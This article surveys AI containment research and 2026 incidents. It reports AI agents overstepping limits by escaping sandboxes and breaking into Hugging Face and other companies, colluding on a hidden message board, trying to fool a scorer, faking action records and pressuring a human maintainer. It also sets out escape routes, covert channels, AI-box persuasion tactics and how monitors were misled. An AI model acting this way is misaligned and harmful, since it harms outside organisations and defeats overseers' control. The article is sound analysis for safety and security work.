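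An incorrigible AI resists shutdown or correction. Haider cites work by Soares and colleagues on an AI designed not to care whether people switch it off. Such an AI would also not care whether people could switch off the systems it builds, so it would not preserve that ability if doing so hindered its goals at all. This is a good reason to want barriers that do not rely on the AI's cooperation, but it does not show that such barriers fail.

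The unverifiability argument uses Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if *A* is provable, then *A* is true" can also prove *A*. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Haider imagines an AI that is meant to build a more powerful successor but acts only when it can prove that the results will be good. The AI cannot simply rely on the successor's proofs, because it cannot prove even that its own are always sound.

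That is a real obstacle to one route to safe self-improvement, but Löb's theorem does not imply Haider's conclusion that an AI cannot reliably prove its own safety. The theorem limits blanket trust in a proof system, but people can still prove particular facts about particular programs. Haider's list therefore adds reasons to doubt that people can give an AI good goals or certify a chain of successors as safe, but no further proof that containment must fail. Haider recommends that people stop pursuing perfect control and instead manage the risk with measures such as monitoring and human oversight.

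### A boxed agent with no reason to get out

There is also a theorem in favor of containment. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that eventually performs at least as well as a human and has no incentive to seek power over the outside world. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The interaction is divided into episodes of limited length. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for the remaining steps.

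The agent's objective is to maximize only its reward for the current episode. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so taking over the world would not increase it. Like the counterfactual oracle, this agent is safe because of its objective. The walls matter because they prevent outside events from affecting its reward.

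The agent also has to believe this, and Cohen and colleagues noticed a way it might not. The agent learns by weighing many possible models of the world against its experience. In one model, its reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody might alter after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the agent's experience equally well, and an agent that adopted the second might trick the operator into having the memory altered.

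Their remedy is to make the agent favor models that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts out about a million times less likely. A model that follows events outside the room during the episode should need extra cells, while one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens does not. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events that the agent caused during the episode. They prove that

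P(from some episode onward, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0.

The proof assumes that the agent's models include the true world and the behavior of a human mentor, who chooses the agent's actions in some early episodes. It also assumes that no one tampers with the computer and that no information leaves the room during an episode. Finally, it assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.

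For this last assumption, Cohen and colleagues offer only what they call preliminary evidence. They looked at successful neural networks for ten simulated control tasks and found that larger environments generally required wider networks. The narrowest successful networks had 8 to 24 units in their widest layer for the three smallest environments, and 400 and 1,600 units for the two largest. But the two largest environments were the same size by the measure they used, so something other than size explains the fourfold difference between them.

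A real laboratory would fail to meet most of these conditions. An agent whose models include the true world must in effect simulate the whole world, and Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "wildly intractable". Any practical version would be an approximation that the theorem does not cover. The agent must also have goals only for the current episode, which present training methods do not guarantee. Laboratories also want agents that use the internet and serve thousands of customers at once, without an operator locked in a room with each copy.

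The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would be safe earlier too, because it would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A language model learns in the opposite order, because it is trained on a large part of the internet before anyone puts it in a room.

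Even if every assumption holds, the agent has reason to please the operator whether or not its answers are true. In the discussion of Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai imagined an operator who lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is "yes", the agent would earn more reward by answering "no", because the operator would otherwise leave and end the rewards. Dai also worried that an agent trying to win over its operator might invent a harmful but very persuasive worldview, which the operator would then spread outside. Paul Christiano objected that people who relied on answers that merely look good would fall behind those with less restricted AI advisers.

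Cohen replied that a catastrophe would be a surprising side effect, since the agent would not be aiming for one, and that operators could learn from bad answers and try again. For example, they could test a research proposal, find its flaw and be better able to judge the next one. This is reasonable where mistakes are visible and reversible, but trial and error would not catch the slow-acting drug.

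### Covert channels

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping information in the room with a glass box inside two concrete ones, a near-vacuum in each gap, and a metal cage to block radio waves. If air leaks into a gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. The design is based on a list of the ways information can cross space, and it blocks or weakens each one.

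Computer security specialists have long known that such lists can miss channels. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every covert channel in even a moderately complex system. A proof that a program does not leak has the same limit, because it covers only the channels in its definition of leaking. For example, Pérez-Acle's rule about secrets compares what a program publishes but not when it publishes it, so a program could obey the rule and still send a message by varying its delays.

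Lampson's solution was to let the customer specify in advance everything an outsider could observe, including the program's effect on the speed of the machine. The system would then enforce this, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. The program would also have to forget everything between uses, which would severely restrict an AI agent working on a project for weeks.

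Such enforcement can greatly reduce performance. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner found in a 1975 response to Lampson that designers could close the ordinary channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones imposed a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but users can still tell the time by other means.

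Lampson's easier alternative, capping the rate of leakage, protects large secrets much better than small ones. If engineers limit a covert channel to one bit per second, an AI whose weights fill 500 gigabytes would need more than 100,000 years to send out a copy of itself, but it could send a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes. Either transfer would need somebody outside to read the channel, such as an accomplice or another copy of the AI.

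## Experiments on whether people can be talked into releasing an AI

Even if every covert channel were closed, somebody would still have to read what the AI writes. Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence could talk that person into releasing it, but it is possible to test how well people resist weaker persuaders. Amateurs began these tests in 2002 with a role-playing game. More recently, researchers have run large experiments on how much language models change people's minds.

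### The AI-box games

People kept telling Yudkowsky that they could always say no to a contained AI. He offered to play the AI and bet that he could change their minds. After two games, he wrote down rules. The players type to each other in private for at least two hours. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may be illogical, drop out of character or refuse to be convinced. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

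Some of the rules favor the AI player. The gatekeeper has sole authority over the release and cannot consult anyone. The AI player decides how every test of the AI turns out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has produced one that works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed.

Neither player may reveal what happened unless both agree. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in an email to a mailing list that people who read a transcript would decide that it would not have convinced them.

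Yudkowsky won the first game in March 2002 and the second that July. He would have owed the gatekeepers $10 and $20 respectively if he had lost. He denies using any trick, and writes in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that he did not bribe his opponent to concede. He later played three more games for much larger sums, won one, lost two and stopped. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game recalled starting it with the intention of ignoring the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. According to LessWrong's page on AI boxing, Justin Corwin also played 26 games as the AI, without a time limit, against people he approached himself, and won many but not all of them.

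Later players had mixed results. The forum user Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and advised that gatekeepers should win by default. Two more gatekeepers then paid $300 each for a game, with the price rising to $750 if they lost. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that both held out, leaving Tuxedage with one win in four games as the AI. The gatekeepers had put the AI's chances at 2% and below 1%, but both said afterwards that they had come close to losing. Tuxedage had been 90% and 85% confident of winning, and later wondered whether the gatekeepers were impressed partly because they had paid so much.

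Most AI players who won kept their logs secret. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes an exception. Pinkgothic, a first-time player who expected to lose, beat a gatekeeper who had given the AI a 0% chance, and the two published their log with a missing part reconstructed from memory. One reader responded much as Yudkowsky had predicted, writing that they would never have done what this gatekeeper did, but added that somebody would.

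In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, Datawitch (2024) could not imagine losing to an ordinary human but gave in after about four hours. The players lived together and had no money at stake. Several readers were unconvinced, and two offered to play the gatekeeper, staking $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000.

These games are good evidence that people who feel sure they will hold out may be wrong. Several gatekeepers had reasoned that no argument could move them because they could not think of one that would, and they were wrong. But the games cannot show how often people give in, because the players were volunteers, the rules and stakes varied from game to game, and a gatekeeper who wins easily has little reason to write about it. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

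Secrecy also hides why the gatekeepers gave in. One of Datawitch's readers pointed out that some might have conceded to make people take AI risk more seriously, and suggested letting a trusted third party read each log and answer only a few such questions. The gatekeepers also didn't believe that conceding would release a real AI, so anyone persuaded by the story had no reason to keep refusing except pride and perhaps some money. A real gatekeeper would have far more to fear, but could also have far more to gain if the AI seemed friendly.

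Even a low failure rate would matter for a box that has to hold every time. If each conversation carried an independent 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be about 63%.

### How far language models change opinions

Controlled experiments can supply the rates that the games lack, but they measure changes in opinion rather than decisions to release an AI. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The strongest models moved the average rating by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.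 A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point.

A later study by many of the same researchers compared models with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders:

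| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The human debaters were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

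When the team asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team also detected no effect on a second decision about donating, which people made four and a half months after the first.

All these people had agreed to a conversation in which the other side argued with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion instead. In the study, 3,160 American voters used a general-purpose assistant for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Their opinions moved by a barely detectable 0.034 standard deviations relative to those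 of people who used the ordinary assistant. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the covert assistant produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

The hidden persuader's main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's assistant, 40% of the people assigned to the persuader never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it. The participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

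### Paying people not to be misled

Participants in these surveys faced no consequences for changing their minds, whereas a gatekeeper would have a reason to resist. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest large experiment to that situation, a quiz in which 888 people were paid for correct answers to two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others could chat with a persuader, either a human paid for success or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuaders argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

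People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when the AI argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did. So people were misled even though they had money at stake and reason to doubt the persuader. Still, about 30% of answers were wrong without any persuader, and the misleading AI changed the outcome on roughly one question in seven.

The effect weakened as people gained experience of the AI. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that after quiz takers had remained confident of the right answer while the AI argued for the wrong one, they went along with the AI 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The experiment ended with the quiz, so it did not measure whether the false beliefs lasted.

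### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

The share of guards who would open the box can't be inferred from an average shift in opinion. An average shift of ten points could come from every guard moving ten points, which might never lead to a release, or from one guard in ten moving from one end of the scale to the other, which eventually would. A containment system depends on its most persuadable guard, and averages are a poor guide to how that person would act.

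A guard with a fixed rule also has an easier task than a quiz taker. Quiz takers had to answer each question, and the persuader was often their only source of information because the researchers had banned web searches. A guard can give the same answer every time without winning the argument or even understanding it. Guards also have training, colleagues and a job to lose, and none of the studies tested people with any of these.

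On the other hand, persuaders in the experiments had a few minutes with each person, while a gatekeeper might work with the same AI every day for years. The persuaders were also either people or ordinary language models. The trend with model size doesn't suggest that somewhat larger models would be irresistibly persuasive, but it comes from models far below superintelligence.

The evidence is more worrying for gatekeepers who have to weigh an AI's arguments than for guards who only have to refuse. Someone who approves an AI's plans or decides whether a new model is safe to release can't always refuse, because the job is to let some things through. Much like the quiz taker, this person has to make a decision with an adviser who may be lying. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that people's sense of whether a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims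 were false (a correlation of 0.05), so a reviewer who relies on an impression of honesty would do badly.

### Gatekeeper procedures

Yudkowsky suggested that others try the game with a committee of gatekeepers. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI player can win over one gatekeeper in four, as Tuxedage did, and that gatekeepers decide independently. If three gatekeepers must all agree, the chance of release falls to 1 in 64. If any one of the three can open the box alone, it rises to 37 in 64. Adding people therefore helps only if release requires their joint consent.

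But the assumption of independence is doubtful. Tailoring an argument to the individual added little to its persuasiveness in the 2025 experiments, so an argument that persuades one committee member may well persuade the others. Members who talk to the AI separately and compare notes might catch it telling them different things, but none of these studies tested a group.

The field experiment gives some support for restricting the topic, since the hidden persuader achieved little because it had so few chances to make its case. But Velez and colleagues had told it to raise basic income only where it fitted naturally, and no more than once in a conversation. An AI that wanted to get out would not have to hold back in this way. Enforcing a topic limit would therefore take something other than the AI's restraint, such as a filter that withholds any reply about its release.

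Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested a limit on the length and speed of an AI's replies. Without the limit, the models wrote about 294 words almost instantly. Limited to about 55 words after a delay of a minute and a half, the AI lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. Its effect fell by 4.2 points to roughly ten, leaving it about as persuasive as a very good human.

Delay may be more useful. The game lets the AI player skip a waiting period, but a real waiting period would give persuasion time to fade. Based on the 2025 figures, around 60% of a conversation's effect would probably be gone if people had to wait a month before acting on it. But they would have to stay away from the AI during that month, which is impractical for anyone who works with it daily.

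Practice might also help. One of Tuxedage's gatekeepers credited published accounts of earlier games with preventing a loss, and Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became more skeptical once they had caught the AI out. Keeping the games secret therefore deprives future gatekeepers of training material, even as it keeps skeptics from dismissing the games. However, eight hours of coaching with a tool for studying the AI did not make debaters significantly more persuasive, and nobody measured whether it made them harder to persuade.

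The strongest of these measures is to give the person who talks to the AI no power to release it. The AI would then have to persuade that person to convince someone else, who could decide using evidence that did not come from the AI. The official game rules this out by giving the gatekeeper both the ability and the right to open the box. Even this separation protects only against release, since an AI's useful output can do harm while the AI is still in the box.

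## Containment failures at AI companies in 2026

In 2026, AI models under test broke into the computer systems of outside organizations without having to persuade a gatekeeper first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have each confirmed at least one case. The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computers. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret string (the flag) as proof. Developers turn off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the model can do without them. The sandbox is then the main protection for everyone else's computers.

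### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet, and it intended each agent to work alone. Because agents often need extra software, OpenAI gave them an internal package service that could go online to fetch it. Both barriers failed at this service. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to reach the internet. The barrier between agents was weaker because nobody had designed the service to keep its users apart, so agents could leave messages there for others to find.

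On May 12, two months before the break-in, an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking others to upload a file it needed. By May 26, agents were using the service to get online, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the service as a message board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not take the service offline until July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed it.

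Engineers then rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw they had found and restarted the tests on July 7. Within about a day, agents were online again by another route. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not realize how significant the message board was.

From July 11 to July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets for users. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrative access to several clusters of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories, read some private data and copied parts of it to public pages. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live platform.

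Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, an alert about different activity led OpenAI's staff to investigate. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The staff linked the Hugging Face intrusion to their agents on July 20, nine days after the break-in began and eight weeks after agents had first reached the internet. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21.

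OpenAI reports that its products and its customers' data were not affected. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, all of which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained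 to be persistent, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a flag. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, came across the board and pooled their efforts. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything.

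But some agents had read the published paper on the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. METR concludes that these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

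OpenAI places more emphasis on a search for ready-made solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI also observed some of them gaining access and collecting credentials because these might be useful to the group later. This behavior fits the theory of basic AI drives.

Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to do unauthorized harm to real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. A few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. METR judges that the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have.

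Training had probably encouraged this. The research model was trained in May and June, when agents could already use the package service to get online and leave messages. Agents sometimes earned rewards for using routes that OpenAI had not intended, and probing for such routes became more common during one of the training runs that led to this model. A hole in a training environment can therefore do lasting damage, because the model may learn to look for similar holes elsewhere.

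OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13 and seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise, and OpenAI's inquiry and repairs. The investigation therefore did not independently check OpenAI's account of the damage. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note saying so.

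The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the research model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read much of the material. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out that this model's analysis was deliberately misleading. The headline numbers are more reliable than the details of any one agent's reasoning, because the investigators could trace messages on the board back to the agents that wrote them.

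OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It now runs risky code in virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer, and has added a second layer of network controls outside each sandbox. It has also extended its monitoring of chain of thought, the text in which a model works out what to do. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had covered the July tests. In later experiments, the software and instructions used in ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

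### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases that the company found among 141,006 test runs. It found a fourth in August. In all four, Anthropic's model, Claude, was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, so Claude did not have to break out of containment to reach the internet.

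Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security firm's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

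These incidents went unnoticed for much longer than OpenAI's. The January case was discovered after about seven months, and the earliest of the other three after about three months. In July, Anthropic was able to contact two of the first three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had reason to think that everything it encountered was simulated. It withdrew that judgment in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes how Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 case from several points, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The hints made Claude more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased toward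 conclusions that let it continue. The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which is itself a language model. When researchers gave it the Mythos 5 transcript afterward, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Claude's chain of thought led it to classify the environment as simulated, even though Claude was not addressing the monitor. With the chain of thought hidden, it flagged about half. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plans, which rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring. However, a newer Anthropic monitor, built specifically to catch and block sandbox escapes, detected the behavior reliably.

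### Meta, Google and a government test

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. A source told CNN (2026) that Meta gives models limited internet access in some tests, and that this test had a rare "issue in the setup". In a letter about the incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable when the stakes are so high and asked for federal standards on testing and containment.

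Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test by Irregular, but the public did not learn of it until September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the breach to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. Willison (2026) notes that Irregular was also involved in the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. One contractor's practices may therefore explain several of the cases, which makes them weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than the number of AI companies involved suggests.

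The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately gave agents unrestricted internet access in one test so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and July 28. Security staff then noticed unusual traffic and shut down every run within an hour. The agents did not try to break into AISI's own systems. The institute found no resulting harm but judged that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

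In the most serious of these failures, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. This is a rare record of an AI trying to persuade a real person to let it past a safeguard, and it supports the idea that a reviewer with a firm procedure can resist such pressure. However, it is only one case, and the maintainer could examine the code directly instead of relying on the AI's description.

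### Repairable mistakes, or containment as it really is

The more hopeful of two readings of these incidents is that they were engineering errors with known remedies. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treats them as containment failures in which long-established security practices still decide the outcome. For example, someone can check whether a machine is online before a test begins. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every test, state what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens.

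Better procedures could have stopped OpenAI's agents at several points. Staff allowed a suspicious test to continue, and the company's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks also contributed to the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, and Anthropic's internal model looked for other targets when it could not reach the intended one. Developers can make such behavior less likely by checking that each task has a legitimate solution.

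Newer models may also try to escape less often. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. But this improvement comes from changes in the models' behavior, so it does not show that the sandbox would hold a model that did try to escape. AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on the model leaving the limits of that containment untested.

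The less hopeful reading is that containment in practice always includes errors of this kind. Large computer systems change constantly, and OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. OpenAI's engineers had tested the sandbox before the incident, and Anthropic and Irregular had months to discover that their machines were online. CNN's source expects the problem to grow, because more capable models need more complex tests, which leave more room for mistakes. A developer may also run tens of thousands of agents at once, so a gap that only one agent in a thousand would find is still likely to be found.

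The package service also illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma on a small scale. It gave agents a way out because it supplied something they needed for their work. OpenAI could remove it from its tests, but many commercial products consist almost entirely of such channels. In an essay that Willison quotes, the cryptographer Matthew Green imagines replacing the package service with email, Slack and shared documents, and the isolated test agents with personal AI assistants. Green argues that this combination has everything a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine) would need.

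On both readings, developers can repair any particular hole once they know about it. The readings differ on whether developers will find the holes before the models do. The incidents include only one clear case of a repair that was then tested. OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, and the fix failed within about a day. It was made hastily by people who did not understand what the agents had been doing, so its failure is little evidence of how well a thorough redesign would work. The more thorough repairs date from July to September 2026, and it is too early to judge them.

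For AGI, the less hopeful reading is better supported. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic made little effort to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of actions, but these were obvious small-scale trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer. Claude did not try to conceal its actions in Anthropic's four cases. Developers still took weeks or months to discover most of the intrusions. At AISI, however, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. A more capable system that tried to avoid human attention would be harder to catch.

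### What case reports cannot show

A break-in becomes public only if it at least partly succeeds and someone detects and discloses it. Google's cases took about four months to become public. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published, and the first round missed the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity, but Claude did much of the reading, so the search shares a weakness with METR's.

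Such accounts rarely include failed attempts. OpenAI's technical report describes one from July 9, when an agent that had broken out of its own sandbox tried to connect to the internet and the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service. If it had stopped after the failed attempt, there would have been no incident to report, and outsiders would probably never have learned that the controls had blocked it.

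It is therefore hard to calculate a failure rate from these cases. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But that total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the rate among runs in which it actually went online may be much higher. At AISI, where every agent had access, Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. Those runs all involved a single difficult challenge, and some had faulty instructions, so this figure is no better as a general estimate.

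Tests in which containment held receive even less attention. Anthropic is an exception. It reported that it had reviewed recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its own sandbox software. Models did exploit various misconfigurations, but they did not compromise any outside system. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the models were trying, which a count of breaches does not measure.

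Staged tests avoid this problem by telling the model to escape and counting every attempt. For *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in 18 sandboxes, each inside a second sandbox for safety. Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half its attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, with a much larger computing budget, escaped from every one of the 18 at least once. Because the researchers planted the weaknesses, these rates measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, not how often a carefully maintained sandbox has one.

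## The case for containment as one safeguard among several

The failures of 2026 are a strong reason not to rely on a sandbox alone, but the organizations responsible have mostly reacted by building better sandboxes. Defenders of containment argue that a barrier is worth having if it makes harm less likely or reveals trouble early enough for people to act, and few of them claim that it could hold a superintelligence forever.

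### Somewhere to run dangerous tests

Someone has to test how well new models can attack computers. Without a secure place to do this, testers must either run the tests anyway and accept the risk, or leave the public to find out after the model's release.

AISI faced this choice after its agents acted against real people in July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened its control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing about two months after the incident.

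AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a December result from one such test. With their cybersecurity safeguards off, both models took over the institute's hardest practice network without human help in every run they completed. The network has no weakness planted for models to find, and GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take it over.

Network owners are better off learning this from a test than from an attack. But the result also weakens the case for containment, because a model that can find its own way through a well-defended network may be able to get out of a sandbox. Unlike Marchand and colleagues' models, the two Astra models had no planted flaws to exploit. Still, testers can close a sandbox much more tightly than a working network, which has to let its users do their jobs.

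Governments have begun to advise on containment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. It tells them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to issue credentials that expire quickly, and to practice the emergency shutdown.

### Chess against a stronger opponent

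Critics sometimes compare containing a superintelligence to playing chess against a far better player, who will win even though nobody can predict the winning moves. An essay on an AI safety forum responds that people set up the board, so they could give themselves a king and three rooks and the AI only a king. The AI then couldn't win however well it played, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

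The essay proposes cutting the AI off from the internet and letting it deal only with people who have no power to release it. Those people would work in shifts, and employers would screen out anyone who seemed easy to manipulate. The AI would have to write dry, unpersuasive answers and avoid certain topics. Since companies have little commercial reason to accept such limits, the essay calls for governments to impose them, as they do on nuclear power plants.

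The analogy is flawed because an AI as restricted as a chess player with only a king can't do any work. Each tool that makes the AI useful also restores some of the power that containment took away, and designers may not notice everything they have left it able to do, as OpenAI found with its package service.

A handicap can still make up for a gap in skill. Another forum user pointed to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Stockfish would beat this user a hundred times in a row even without its queen, but would usually lose if it also gave up its rooks. The same limits might therefore contain an AI somewhat more capable than its keepers but fail against one vastly more capable.

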